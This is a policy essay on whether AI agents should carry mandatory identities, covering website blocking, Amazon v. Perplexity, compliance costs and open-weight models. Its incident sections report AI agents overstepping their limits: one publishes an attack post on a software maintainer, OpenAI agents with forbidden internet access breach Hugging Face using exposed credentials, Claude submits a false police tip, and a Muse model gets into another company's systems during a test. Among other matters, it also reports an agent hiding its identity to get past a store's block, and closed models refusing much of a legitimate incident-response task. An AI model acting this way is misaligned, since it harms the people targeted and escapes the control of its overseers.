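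Recognizing an agent can make it easier for a website to block it. According to Cloudflare's documentation, since 15 September 2026 new websites on Cloudflare have by default blocked agents from pages that carry advertising, while still letting search engines read them, though owners can change the setting. The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* attributes the different treatment to money, because search engines send readers back to websites and other bots often do not. Under this default, an agent that openly identifies itself may get less access than one that passes for a person.

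A large provider has more ways around such a block. It can negotiate with a chain of shops or pay a publisher, and Cloudflare now sells tools that let sites charge agents for access. *Cloudflare's troubling shift from guardian to gatekeeper*, an essay in Tech Policy Press, argues that blocking crawlers, the programs that collect web pages in bulk, would hurt researchers and small start-ups, while large companies would still get what they needed through paid deals. The same could happen with agents, though shops have an incentive to admit agents that newspapers lack with crawlers, because a shop makes money when an agent buys something.

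Unsigned agents also risk being mistaken for malicious bots. Cloudflare's Precursor software watches how a visitor behaves throughout a session, including how the cursor moves, and Lee and Elmore counted 206 million of its evaluations on 73,438 sites and other domains in one day. They also announced stronger measures for late 2026, with which sites could put legitimate shopping agents in a queue and feed malicious bots fake prices or stock levels. If the software mistook the neighbour's agent for a malicious bot, the agent might compare shoes using fake prices, and she would have no obvious way to find out.

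An agent that a shop's website lets in must still be able to pay. Visa and Mastercard have their own programmes for agents, and Cloudflare lists Visa among the companies that have implemented Web Bot Auth. A card network could be a more powerful gatekeeper than any shop, because its refusal would apply at every merchant that takes the card. A small operator's access depends largely on whether individuals can enrol or only companies, and on the checks and fees involved. An agent outside these programmes can still pay by entering its owner's card number on an ordinary checkout page, as long as shops and banks accept such payments without checking whether a human made them.

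#### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-documented dispute over which agents a website lets in involves Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. Comet runs on the user's own computer and includes an optional assistant that can shop for them. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. Comet's assistant accessed the store anyway. Perplexity chose not to send a User-Agent line that would have revealed when the assistant was active, and the dispute centered on this choice because Amazon could have used the line to block the assistant. Amazon also alleges that Perplexity altered the line after Amazon first detected and blocked the assistant, which Perplexity disputes. Amazon had launched its own agents in 2025.

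Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge, after describing the question as a close call, ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon customers' accounts. The appeals court suspended the order during the appeal and cancelled it on 4 August.

The Ninth Circuit reasoned that the anti-hacking law applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, which means entering it. Comet sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but only the browser on the user's computer communicates with Amazon. On this reasoning, the user enters Amazon's computers, and the assistant is her tool. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading could expose ordinary shoppers to criminal liability for helping Perplexity. They found Amazon's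 evidence of harm weak. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping website, and that website was not Amazon's.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On 10 September the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The August decision sent the case back to the district court, so Amazon can still try to prove its claims there with more evidence.

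The ruling is narrow, but its reasoning favours people who run agents at home. If the model and the browser are both on the neighbour's computer, no outside company is involved, and she is even more clearly the one who visits the shop. An agent whose browser runs on a provider's servers may be in a weaker position, because those servers contact the shop directly, but the judges did not decide that case. By contrast, Cloudflare's signed agents category best suits remote browsing platforms.

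Even after Perplexity's victory, Amazon does not have to let any agent in. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service, and *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) likewise distinguishes setting rules for a site from invoking computer crime laws. Amazon also bans Meta's Muse, so it seems to be keeping rivals of every size away from its customers rather than favouring large AI providers.

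Perplexity got its assistant into Amazon's store by not identifying it. A law that required agents to identify themselves would end that tactic. It would help Amazon find agents that cause harm, but it would also let Amazon reliably refuse a competitor, unless the law limited refusals too, as the AI AGENT Act attempts to do.

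## How much safety would traceability add?

The safety argument for mandatory identity is that victims of an untraceable agent have no recourse, as Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) warn. They propose giving each agent a pseudonymous identifier that a registry could link to a legal person. On the evidence so far, this rule would probably make some careless owners more careful. It would do little about determined attackers or providers that lose control of their own models.

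### From a name to more careful owners

An identifier reduces harm only through further steps, and each of them needs something that the identifier doesn't provide.

| Step | What it needs besides an identifier |
|---|---|
| The victim links the harm to an agent | The victim's own logs of which identifier came with which request |
| The victim finds a defendant | A registry entry that is true and up to date, and a registry that answers |
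| The defendant pays | A court with jurisdiction, a law that makes the owner liable, and an owner with money |
| Owners take more care | Owners who know they may be liable and are able to supervise their agents |
| Websites cut off repeat offenders | Verifiers that check for revoked identities, and a limit on fresh identities for the same owner |
| Investigators stop an attack sooner | The deployer's logs, and a contact who replies at weekends |

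A simple formula shows how far identity deters carelessness. If an agent causes a loss L, its owner can expect to pay

E = L × d × t × c × s

where d is the chance that the victim notices the harm and connects it to an agent, t is the chance of tracing the agent to its owner, c is the chance that a court can reach the owner and holds her liable, and s is the share of the loss she can afford. Identity raises only t.

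Suppose an agent's mistaken order costs a shop $1,000, and take made-up values of 0.5 for d, 0.6 for c and 0.5 for s. The agent's owner then expects to pay $30 if shops can trace one agent in five, and $135 if they can trace nine in ten. If $100 of supervision would have prevented the mistake, it saves the owner money only at the higher tracing rate. But if courts could reach only half as many owners, the expected payment at that rate would fall to $67.50, which is less than the supervision costs.

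The formula also assumes that an owner who wants to be careful knows how. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) questions this, warning that monitoring and enforcement, two standard remedies when one party acts for another, might not work for agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. An owner who can't supervise her agent may respond to liability by giving it fewer powers or switching it off. Either step would also reduce harm, but she would lose useful work.

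### Three incidents from 2026

#### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain Matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. In February 2026 he rejected code from an agent that called itself MJ Rathbun, and the agent responded with a 1,100-word blog post attacking him. According to Willison (2026), the agent appeared to run on OpenClaw. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog), Shambaugh called the agent untraceable and asked for rules on agent identification, operator liability and traceable ownership, which platforms would have to enforce.

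The operator later came forward without giving a name. They described the agent as a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software, and said they had neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. They did not explain why they left the agent running for six days afterwards. On The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post on its own, 20% that the operator directed it and 5% that a human was pretending to be an agent. Outsiders have no logs beyond the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where it submitted code, so he could not be sure which it was, and knowing the operator's name would not have been enough to settle it.

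Of the three incidents, a mandatory identity would probably have helped most in this one. Shambaugh could have written to the operator on the first day, and an operator whose name was attached to the agent might have supervised it more closely. The operator said they usually answered the agent's reports of GitHub comments with "you respond, dont ask me". But the operator had set up separate accounts for the agent. Someone who wanted to avoid an identity rule could have let the agent pose as a human contributor, and enforcement would then have depended on GitHub detecting it.

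It is unclear whether the agent used open-weight models, because the operator did not say which models it ran on. The operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. An identity for each provider would therefore have helped less than one for the deployer. The providers presumably had billing details, so a court order might have revealed the operator's name even without an agent registry.

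#### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's agents, which ran on closed models, attacked Hugging Face from 9 to 13 July, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it did not know which model was behind the attack, Axios reported in *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

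OpenAI identified the source. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July started an investigation that connected the agents to Hugging Face the next day, and the company disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July. Attribution took eleven days from the start of the attack and four from the victim's disclosure.

The link emerged almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the sequence from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. On 16 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials that OpenAI had found in its own investigation, and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them.

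A mandatory identity would not have prevented this breach. OpenAI meant to keep these agents off the internet, so it would have had no reason to give them an identity for dealing with outside websites, and the agents used other people's credentials anyway. Faster attribution would have helped, because the agents went on to attack OpenAI's internal networks until 19 July, but it would have required OpenAI's name on traffic OpenAI did not know about. Better communication inside the company might have helped more. One of its teams had noticed agents with forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp the extent of the problem.

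The breach also gives a reason not to make open models harder to use. Forlini reports that Hugging Face first turned to Anthropic's closed models for help responding, but they refused much of the work, so the team switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. An identity rule for agents that visit websites would probably not affect a model that a company uses on its own records, but a broader rule could.

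#### The Philadelphia tip

On 18 July, Anthropic's closed model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police website. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) explains that Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The model suggested in a form on the site that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website's records show that the tip went to spam and never reached the police.

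The police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after the tip. If the form had recorded an agent identity and someone had checked the spam folder, the police could have contacted Anthropic in July. This would have shortened the delay but not prevented the submission, and the harm was small either way.

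A tip line is also an awkward place to require identification. Some witnesses want to stay anonymous, and a website can't easily tell whether an unidentified visitor is an agent hiding its identity or a person with none to show. To keep out unidentified agents, the police might have to ask every visitor to prove that they are human. Hadfield and colleagues acknowledge this burden on people and want identity systems to minimise it.

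In two of these three incidents, a large provider was running its own closed model, and nobody has shown that the third involved open weights. The incidents are therefore weak evidence that open-weight deployers are the main source of untraceable harm. But three well-known incidents are not a fair sample. The public knows about the two involving large providers partly because those companies investigated themselves and published their findings, which a criminal with a downloaded model would not do. OpenAI expects open-source models to soon reach capabilities comparable to those of its agents, so the case for tracing self-run agents rests more on what they may do in future than on what they have done.

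### Copies, shared tasks and stolen keys

Number plates work partly because cars can't copy themselves. Hadfield and colleagues point out that AI agents can fork into separate versions, run as identical clones or merge with other agents, and they want identity systems to track an agent's ancestry and permissions when any of this happens.

Suppose the neighbour who runs OpenClaw starts ten copies of her agent with the same key. A shop harmed by one of them can still find her, but it can't tell which copy was responsible, and revoking the key would stop all ten. She could give each copy its own key, but her software would then have to issue, protect and revoke keys for processes that may last only a few seconds.

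Responsibility is harder to assign when a task is split among agents with different owners. During the Hugging Face breach, agents that were supposed to work separately shared discoveries and took on goals from one another. They all belonged to OpenAI, so it was clear which company was responsible. If they had belonged to several hundred deployers, investigators could have used the agents' identities to name each deployer, but perhaps none of them would have asked for anything harmful. Legal rules would still be needed to divide the blame.

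Stolen keys can point investigators to the wrong person. OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet that gave them access to existing users' accounts. An investigator who relied on those credentials would have investigated the users first. A thief who copied the neighbour's key could likewise direct suspicion at her, and the more weight shops and courts put on a valid signature, the harder it would be for her to prove her innocence. Keys that expire quickly limit the damage from theft but don't help against prompt injection, because the hijacked agent signs with its own genuine key.

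### Identity rules for people and phone calls

South Korea has tried mandatory identity nationally, though for people rather than AI agents. From 2007, large websites had to verify a user's real identity, usually with a national registration number, before she could post. From 2009, the rule covered sites with more than 100,000 visitors a day. Users could still post under a nickname, but the site kept a record of who was behind it, much as a registry would record who owns an agent.

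The effect on abuse seems to have been modest. Malicious comments fell from 13.9% of the total in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008, according to the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator. There was no control group, so the fall could have other causes. However, Daegon Cho and colleagues compared forum posts from before and after the law and found a significant reduction in swearing and similar behaviour.

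The law also created a security risk, because websites now held identity records for most of the people who posted on them. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law in August 2012. It found too little public benefit to justify the restriction on speech, and noted that users had moved to foreign sites.

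Foreign rivals could avoid the rule more easily than Korean companies could. In 2009, YouTube switched off uploads and comments for accounts set to South Korea instead of verifying its users. Users could get around the block by choosing another country. Korean press reports put YouTube's share of online video viewing at about 2% in 2008 and more than 70% in 2013. Smartphones spread over the same years, so the law can't explain the whole change. Still, Korean video sites had to verify their users while their largest foreign competitor did not. A national agent registry could have a similar effect if it applied to domestic deployers but let foreign agents in without checks.

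Caller-ID authentication in the United States is technically closer to the proposals for agents because it uses digital signatures. Since June 2021, large phone companies have had to sign calls on the internet-based parts of their networks, under a standard called STIR/SHAKEN. Most smaller companies had until 2022 or 2023. The company that signs a call grades it A, B or C. An A means the company knows the customer and knows that she has the right to use the number. A B means it knows the customer but not whether she has that right. A C means it took the call from another network and can vouch for neither.

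Signatures have not stopped robocalls. YouMail, which makes call-blocking software, estimated that there were 50.5 billion of them in 2021 and 52.8 billion in 2024. These totals include legitimate calls such as appointment reminders, and we can't tell from them how many calls there would have been without the rule. Calls lose their signatures when they pass through older equipment. TransNexus, which sells and monitors the technology, measured calls through 2024 and found that fewer than half of all calls still had a signature when they arrived. Some robocalls arrived with valid signatures, including some with the top grade.

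A valid signature on a phone call doesn't show that the caller is honest, and spammers likewise learned to authenticate their email. But investigators can use the signature to identify the phone company that vouched for the call. They can start there instead of working back through every network in between, and regulators can make other networks refuse traffic from a company that keeps vouching for fraudulent calls. The equivalent for agents would be to hold identity issuers responsible for whom they register, which would give issuers a reason to turn away applicants they can't easily check.

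### Would the rule bind only the law-abiding?

Critics of identity rules object that people with bad intentions will evade them. The economist James Broughel discusses this objection in his response to an essay by Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson. The essay proposes capital requirements for "untethered" agents, which nobody can trace to an accountable person or institution. Such agents could avoid official channels by using private hardware, stolen credentials and cryptocurrency, in which case the requirements would mostly catch law-abiding agents.

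Broughel accepts that the costs fall on people who comply, but thinks the same is true of any regulation. Banks must verify their customers, for instance, and some criminals still open accounts with false papers or shell companies, but nobody takes this as a reason to abandon the checks. He would judge a rule by whether it improves behaviour among people whose choices it can change.

Broughel also explains that a duty on verifiers could affect agents that never register, because payment firms and computing providers would refuse to serve them. He compares an unregistered agent to a ship without a flag, which nobody forces to register but has trouble finding a port. He concedes that this works only if the agent needs something from the lawful economy.

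A fraudulent shopping agent needs a shop to accept its order and a bank to process its payment, so checks by both could stop it. The agents in the three incidents bought nothing from their victims. One published a blog post, others broke into servers and another filled in a public form. For harms like these, a rule is most likely to influence hobbyists such as MJ Rathbun's operator, who was inattentive but had no evident criminal plan.

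An estimate of the rule's marginal effect should also count the harmless agents it would shut out. From 2013, the US Justice Department's Operation Choke Point pressed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. The department ended it in 2017 after acknowledging that it was hurting legitimate companies. Broughel blames the choice of targets, not the use of intermediaries. But shops that risk a penalty for admitting unidentified agents could become as cautious as those banks. Even if an identity rule led a careless operator to start reading what his agent publishes, it could also lead the neighbour to give up on an agent that has never done any harm.

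## How could identity rules favour large AI providers?

A rule that made the neighbour give up her agent would exclude her, but her exclusion alone would hardly help Meta. The rule would entrench large providers only if it also weakened the small firms and self-run agents that compete with them. That could happen if small operators pay more per task to comply, if shops prefer names they already know, or if a competitor controls the register. Identity can also help small operators, because it lets an unknown operator show that her agent is reliable.

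### Fixed costs

Suppose an operator must spend F a year on compliance however little its agents do, for example on paperwork, secure key storage and an audit. It also spends v on each task, such as the cost of signing a request. If its agents carry out q tasks a year, then

average cost per task = F/q + v

The figures below are made up and leave out v, which would be tiny. F is $50,000 in every row except the last. The large provider offers 20 agents and releases 10 model versions a year, while the mid-sized firm has two agents and releases four versions. The small deployer has one agent and modifies its open-weight model every month.

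| What the operator pays for | Large provider, 1 billion tasks | Mid-sized firm, 1 million tasks | Small deployer, 2,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company | $0.00005 | $0.05 | $25 |
| Each agent | $0.001 | $0.10 | $25 |
| Each model version | $0.0005 | $0.20 | $300 |
| The company, if F is only $20 | $0.00000002 | $0.00002 | $0.01 |

At $25 a task, few people would use an agent to buy running shoes. If F is $20, the small deployer still pays 500,000 times as much per task as the large provider, but the difference is only a cent, too little to drive anyone away. The size of F therefore matters more than the ratio between the operators' costs. Charging per agent would narrow the gap a little, because large providers tend to offer more agents. Charging per model version would be worst for open-weight deployers, because the freedom to modify a model is a main reason to choose an open-weight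 one.

The June draft of the AI AGENT Act would register operators, which resembles the first row, while an A-corp for every agent would be closer to the second. Small operators could also share the cost if the rules allowed it. For example, 500 deployers with 2,000 tasks each would pay five cents a task if they registered together.

F includes more than money. When the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on agent security in 2026, ACT, a trade association for app developers, warned that programmes often exclude small firms without any explicit rule, because they are designed for firms with "hyperscale capacity or extensive administrative resources". *Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Oh Lam, 2026) reports that ACT was the only one of more than 80 commenters to address the effect on competition directly.

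### One signature for all customers

A large provider can identify its agent once on behalf of all its customers. The cloud browser in OpenAI's ChatGPT Work signs its requests with OpenAI's keys, and each signature points to chatgpt.com, so the customer who sent the agent doesn't have to do anything. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* explains that Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which filter traffic for websites, already recognise these signatures. A shop on Vercel doesn't have to change any settings, and a shop on one of the others can find ChatGPT by name in a menu.

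This bundling also makes it harder to leave a provider. A travel agency that moved from a provider's agent to an open-weight model on its own servers would have to get its own identity and build a new record with each airline and hotel site.

But a company can sign for its customers without developing models. A hosting company could run open-weight models for thousands of small businesses and identify all their agents, much as Browserbase signs for agents that use its browsers. This would preserve competition between models, though it would still push people to stop running models on their own machines.

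### Familiar names

Cautious shops will tend to admit agents from providers they know, but large providers would have an advantage even if shops judged every agent purely on its record. Suppose one in 10,000 of a small, honest deployer's tasks leads to a complaint. After 2,000 tasks, she will probably have had no complaints. But a deployer whose agent draws complaints ten times as often would also have a clean record about 14% of the time, so a shop can't be sure which of them it is dealing with. A provider with a billion tasks can establish its complaint rate almost exactly. The small deployer may need years to produce the same evidence, and she would have to start again if she lost her identity.

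### Raising rivals' costs

Large providers could profit from an identity rule even if it costs them money. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained that a dominant firm can gain from an industry-wide cost increase if the increase raises the market price by more than it raises the firm's own average cost.

Suppose small operators charge $1.00 for an errand, which stops a large provider from charging more. A new rule adds ten cents per errand to the small operators' costs but only one cent to the provider's. If the small operators raise their price to $1.10, the provider can do the same and earn nine cents more per errand, which increases its total profit if it doesn't lose too many customers. A fixed yearly cost helps the provider more slowly. It doesn't change the cost of one more errand, so the provider benefits mainly when some competitors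 leave the market.

This works only if the operators who bear the extra cost are the ones who keep the provider's prices down. Open-weight models seem to put pressure on prices. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat leading Anthropic and OpenAI models in blind tests of front-end coding at roughly 40% lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). But a hosting company that runs K3 for many customers can spread the cost of meeting identity rules almost as thinly as OpenAI can. If a rule drove out only the people who run K3 themselves, the hosted version would still limit what OpenAI could charge, so the rule would exclude small deployers without doing much to entrench providers.

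The effect doesn't depend on motive. A company could support an identity rule purely for safety and still profit from it.

### Who writes the standard and runs the register

A company that controls the register could delay its rivals' applications, set requirements that suit its own products or learn its rivals' plans from their paperwork. It could also gain an advantage less openly by getting its own design adopted as the standard.

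Wallsten and Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, consider agent identity the clearest example of this risk. Every other firm would have to build for whichever design NIST chose, giving the firm behind it a lasting advantage. They doubt that making the standard voluntary would help much, because courts could use it to judge whether a company was negligent, federal agencies could require it in contracts, and insurers could ask for it before offering cover.

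There is also reason to expect less trouble. The comments to NIST came from model providers, cloud platforms, identity companies and many others, and no part of this market is concentrated enough for one firm to dictate the rules. The companies promoting identity schemes include Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy and Cloudflare, none of which is a leading developer of AI models. If one of their schemes became the standard, OpenAI and the neighbour might both have to pay the company behind it. Cybersecurity Dive reports that TechNet, a trade group for technology companies, asked for identification systems that work with one another so that they don't lock out newcomers.

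A provider that issued identities to its business customers would have more direct control. In *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*, Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) recall that in mid-2025 Anthropic cut off the coding start-up Windsurf from its Claude models after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Windsurf could still use other models, but if Anthropic had also issued its agents' identities, Windsurf might have lost access to websites on the same day. Ramzanali and Wheeler want to forbid model providers from discriminating against customers who compete with them, and the same principle could apply to identity issuers.

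### How identity could help newcomers

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof explained how good used cars can disappear from a market. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so average quality falls and buyers offer even less.

Unidentified agents could run into a similar problem. Suppose a shop earns $10 on an order from an honest agent and loses $100 on a fraudulent one. If a share p of unidentified agents is fraudulent, the shop's average profit per order is

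10(1 − p) − 100p

This falls below zero once p exceeds about 9%. The shop would then do best to refuse all unidentified agents, even though more than nine in ten of them may be honest. Some honest owners would switch to a large provider's agent, which would raise p among the remaining unidentified agents and lead more shops to refuse them.

A large provider can rely on its name to avoid this problem. The neighbour needs another way to stand out, so a cheap, reliable identity could help her more than it helps Meta. The identity must be hard to replace, though, because a clean record means little if someone with a bad one can simply start again. Checking who is behind the agent would prevent this at modest cost, while a bond would protect shops better but require money up front.

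Identity could also replace cruder filters, such as checks on internet addresses. Panero's *OpenAI Use Case*, a set of slides for an IETF meeting, describes lists of addresses as "brittle and clunky" even for OpenAI, but they still favour a company that can publish such a list over someone running an agent on a laptop at home. Replacing address checks with signatures would help the home user if shops were willing to consider a signature they had never seen before.

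A law could go further and give registered operators access to the largest platforms, as the AI AGENT Act would. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill would also have the FTC write special rules for agents affiliated with those platforms. For a small company that Amazon blocks today, the benefit of guaranteed access could outweigh the burden of paperwork, but registration without access rights would be mostly a burden.

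### Evidence from European privacy law

No country has required identity for AI agents long enough to measure the effects. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a useful comparison because it also imposed compliance duties on firms of every size. It became enforceable on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) studied the vendors that supply websites with services such as advertising and visitor statistics. The researchers used software to open the home pages of more than 27,000 popular websites as if from France, and recorded which vendors each page contacted. They did this just before the deadline and 13 more times by the end of the year. One week after the deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4.

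The small vendors lost more than the large ones. To measure concentration, Johnson and colleagues squared each vendor's percentage share of the market and added the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and close to zero for a market of many tiny firms. This index rose by 17%, from 146 to 171, and by 25% among advertising vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor, and then dropped one, kept Google 98.9% of the time. When the researchers left out Google and Facebook, concentration fell slightly, so those two companies account for the increase.

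This looks like the preference for familiar names, with websites acting as the verifiers. Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites may have thought large vendors offered better products or posed less legal risk. Concentration rose by similar amounts on sites with and without a tool for cookie notices or consent, which suggests that websites rather than their visitors made these choices.

The increase was mostly temporary. By the end of 2018, both the number of vendors and their concentration had returned to about their earlier levels, although advertising remained 6.3% more concentrated. Regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have decided the risk was low. The study also had no control group, because the GDPR applies to foreign websites with European visitors. The researchers therefore trust the one-week results more than the later ones.

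The decline in apps was larger and lasted longer. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%. In their explanation, which resembles the cost formula above, a developer launches an app if she expects it to earn more than the fixed cost of making it. The GDPR raised that cost and reduced what apps could earn from personal data, so fewer apps were worth launching.

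Most of the apps that left had few users, but the new apps that never launched were a bigger loss. Developers can't reliably predict which apps will succeed, so a rule that halves the number of attempts also prevents many successes. The number of new apps that became successful fell by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers and found that one in seven had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements, and one in eleven had finished an app but chosen not to launch it.

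This study has no clean control group either, and entry had begun to fall before May 2018. Developers may have anticipated the law, or something else may also have reduced entry. Entry fell by about half in Apple's store too, so a change in Google's own policies is an unlikely cause.

The GDPR is only a loose comparison for agent identity rules. It changed how companies could handle and profit from data, whereas a basic identity rule would require one check and a key. The app study counted apps rather than measuring companies' market shares, so it is better evidence of exclusion than of entrenchment. Shops also have more reason to accept an agent than websites had to keep a minor advertising vendor, because a shop that refuses an agent loses an order.

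In other ways the GDPR figures may understate the problem. Registration under the AI AGENT Act would bring continuing duties, such as keeping detailed records, so it would resemble the GDPR more than a bare identity requirement would. App developers also had some revenue to offset their costs, whereas the neighbour earns nothing from her agent, which only saves her time.

### The quarrel over open-weight models

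Large AI companies' views on open-weight models became the subject of a public dispute in 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that such models are harder to keep safe because developers cannot withdraw access, update safeguards or prevent misuse after releasing them. OpenAI warned about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of another company's model. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* points out that both companies would benefit from greater scrutiny of their open competitors.

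David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, had already accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or steering regulation to one's own advantage. In October 2025 he called its approach a "strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025). According to Fortune (2026), the full charge is that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, and that those rules eliminate start-ups and open models.

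The dispute grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July and some US officials considered restricting Chinese models. On 24 July, a group of companies defended open weights in an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). PPC Land counts 77 signatories. OpenAI and Google signed, leaving Anthropic as the only leading lab that declined, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

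Three days later, Amodei wrote in a post for Anthropic that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and he called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance* reports that he accepted that a ban on Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said this had never been his goal. He prefers export controls on chips, measures against distillation, and safety tests for any sufficiently powerful model, open or closed (SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026)).

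Amodei's opposition to a ban counts against the simplest version of Sacks's charge, but mandatory tests could still cost a small developer more per user than they cost Anthropic. His position is compatible with both sincere concern and commercial interest, so we can't infer from it which one drives him.

MacCarthy (2026), who has no model to sell, reaches a similar conclusion about testing in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. The Trump administration's voluntary safety reviews apparently leave out open models, and he sees no reason for the exemption. Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 got into another company's systems during a test, and Meta plans to release the weights of version 1.2. He argues that releasing the weights doesn't make the newer model any safer. He opposes a general ban on open models but would outlaw those that fail a review, and he expects Hugging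 Face and the big cloud companies to enforce this.

Critics reply that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model after it passes. MacCarthy answers that users can sometimes do the same to a closed model through fine-tuning (further training). But a closed model's provider can cut those users off, while no one can recall the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

These arguments all concern which models developers may release. Agent identity is a separate question, since a registered company can still run an untested model. Someone could consistently support strict model tests and oppose agent registration, or the reverse.

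The companies have said less about agent identity. Panero and Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* makes a technical case for signed requests, which does not amount to support for a legal duty. Anthropic (2026) went further in its March comments to NIST. It wants AI developers to identify their agents so that websites can tell them apart from malicious bots, but insists that identity standards "must serve accountability, not gatekeeping". It argues that if identification mainly helped intermediaries to block agents or charge them by default, honest developers would suffer and others would have a reason to hide. It wants each website's owner to decide whether to block or charge agents, and it opposes prescriptive technical mandates.

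That is nearly the opposite of asking for rules that only Anthropic could meet. It also suits Anthropic's business, because an intermediary such as Cloudflare could charge Anthropic's own agents for access. The company asks NIST to recognise standards from industry-led bodies such as the Agentic AI Foundation, to which it donated its protocol for connecting models to tools. Such bodies can work quickly and keep their standards open, but hobbyists can't send engineers to every meeting as a large company can. Anthropic's comments on identity discuss developers, intermediaries and website owners, but not people who run agents for themselves.

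## Can someone who runs an open-weight model meet the requirements?

People who run agents for themselves can give a register their name and a public key as easily as Anthropic can. They would find it harder to keep a certificate for the agent's behaviour, because they can change the agent after it is tested. Proving which model is running takes hardware that few homes have. The number of people a mandate would exclude therefore depends on which of these three requirements it includes.

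### Who runs open-weight agents

Hobbyists like the neighbour are the most visible group. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) describes a major update to OpenClaw, the program she uses. 爱范儿's *OpenClaw史上最大更新来了，快凉的龙虾拿到了大结果* (2026) reports that the new installer looks for ChatGPT or Claude subscriptions, keys to online models, and models already on the computer. A self-run agent may therefore use a closed model. A rule aimed at self-run agents would also cover people whose agents use closed models, and would not cover people who use an open-weight model through a company.

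Other deployers have different reasons to choose open weights. Start-ups want low prices. Hospitals and banks may want to keep records on their own machines, and researchers need to inspect and alter a model. Companies such as Baseten, Fireworks and Together AI host open models for other businesses. Fireworks alone processes more than 40 trillion tokens (the word fragments in which the industry measures use) a day on models that its customers have customised, according to Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*

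Open-weight use grew quickly in 2026. On Vercel's gateway, which gives developers access to many companies' models, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 11% in April to 36% in July. It reached 56% in August, when open-weight models accounted for only 14% of spending (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). By October, the token share had passed 70% (heise online, 2026). The share is lower among the thousands of larger businesses that Databricks, a data company, tracks, where it rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*).

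These figures mostly describe models on company servers. A gateway counts only the traffic that passes through it, so it misses models running on personal laptops. There seems to be no good count of self-run agents. Lambert calls all the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise".

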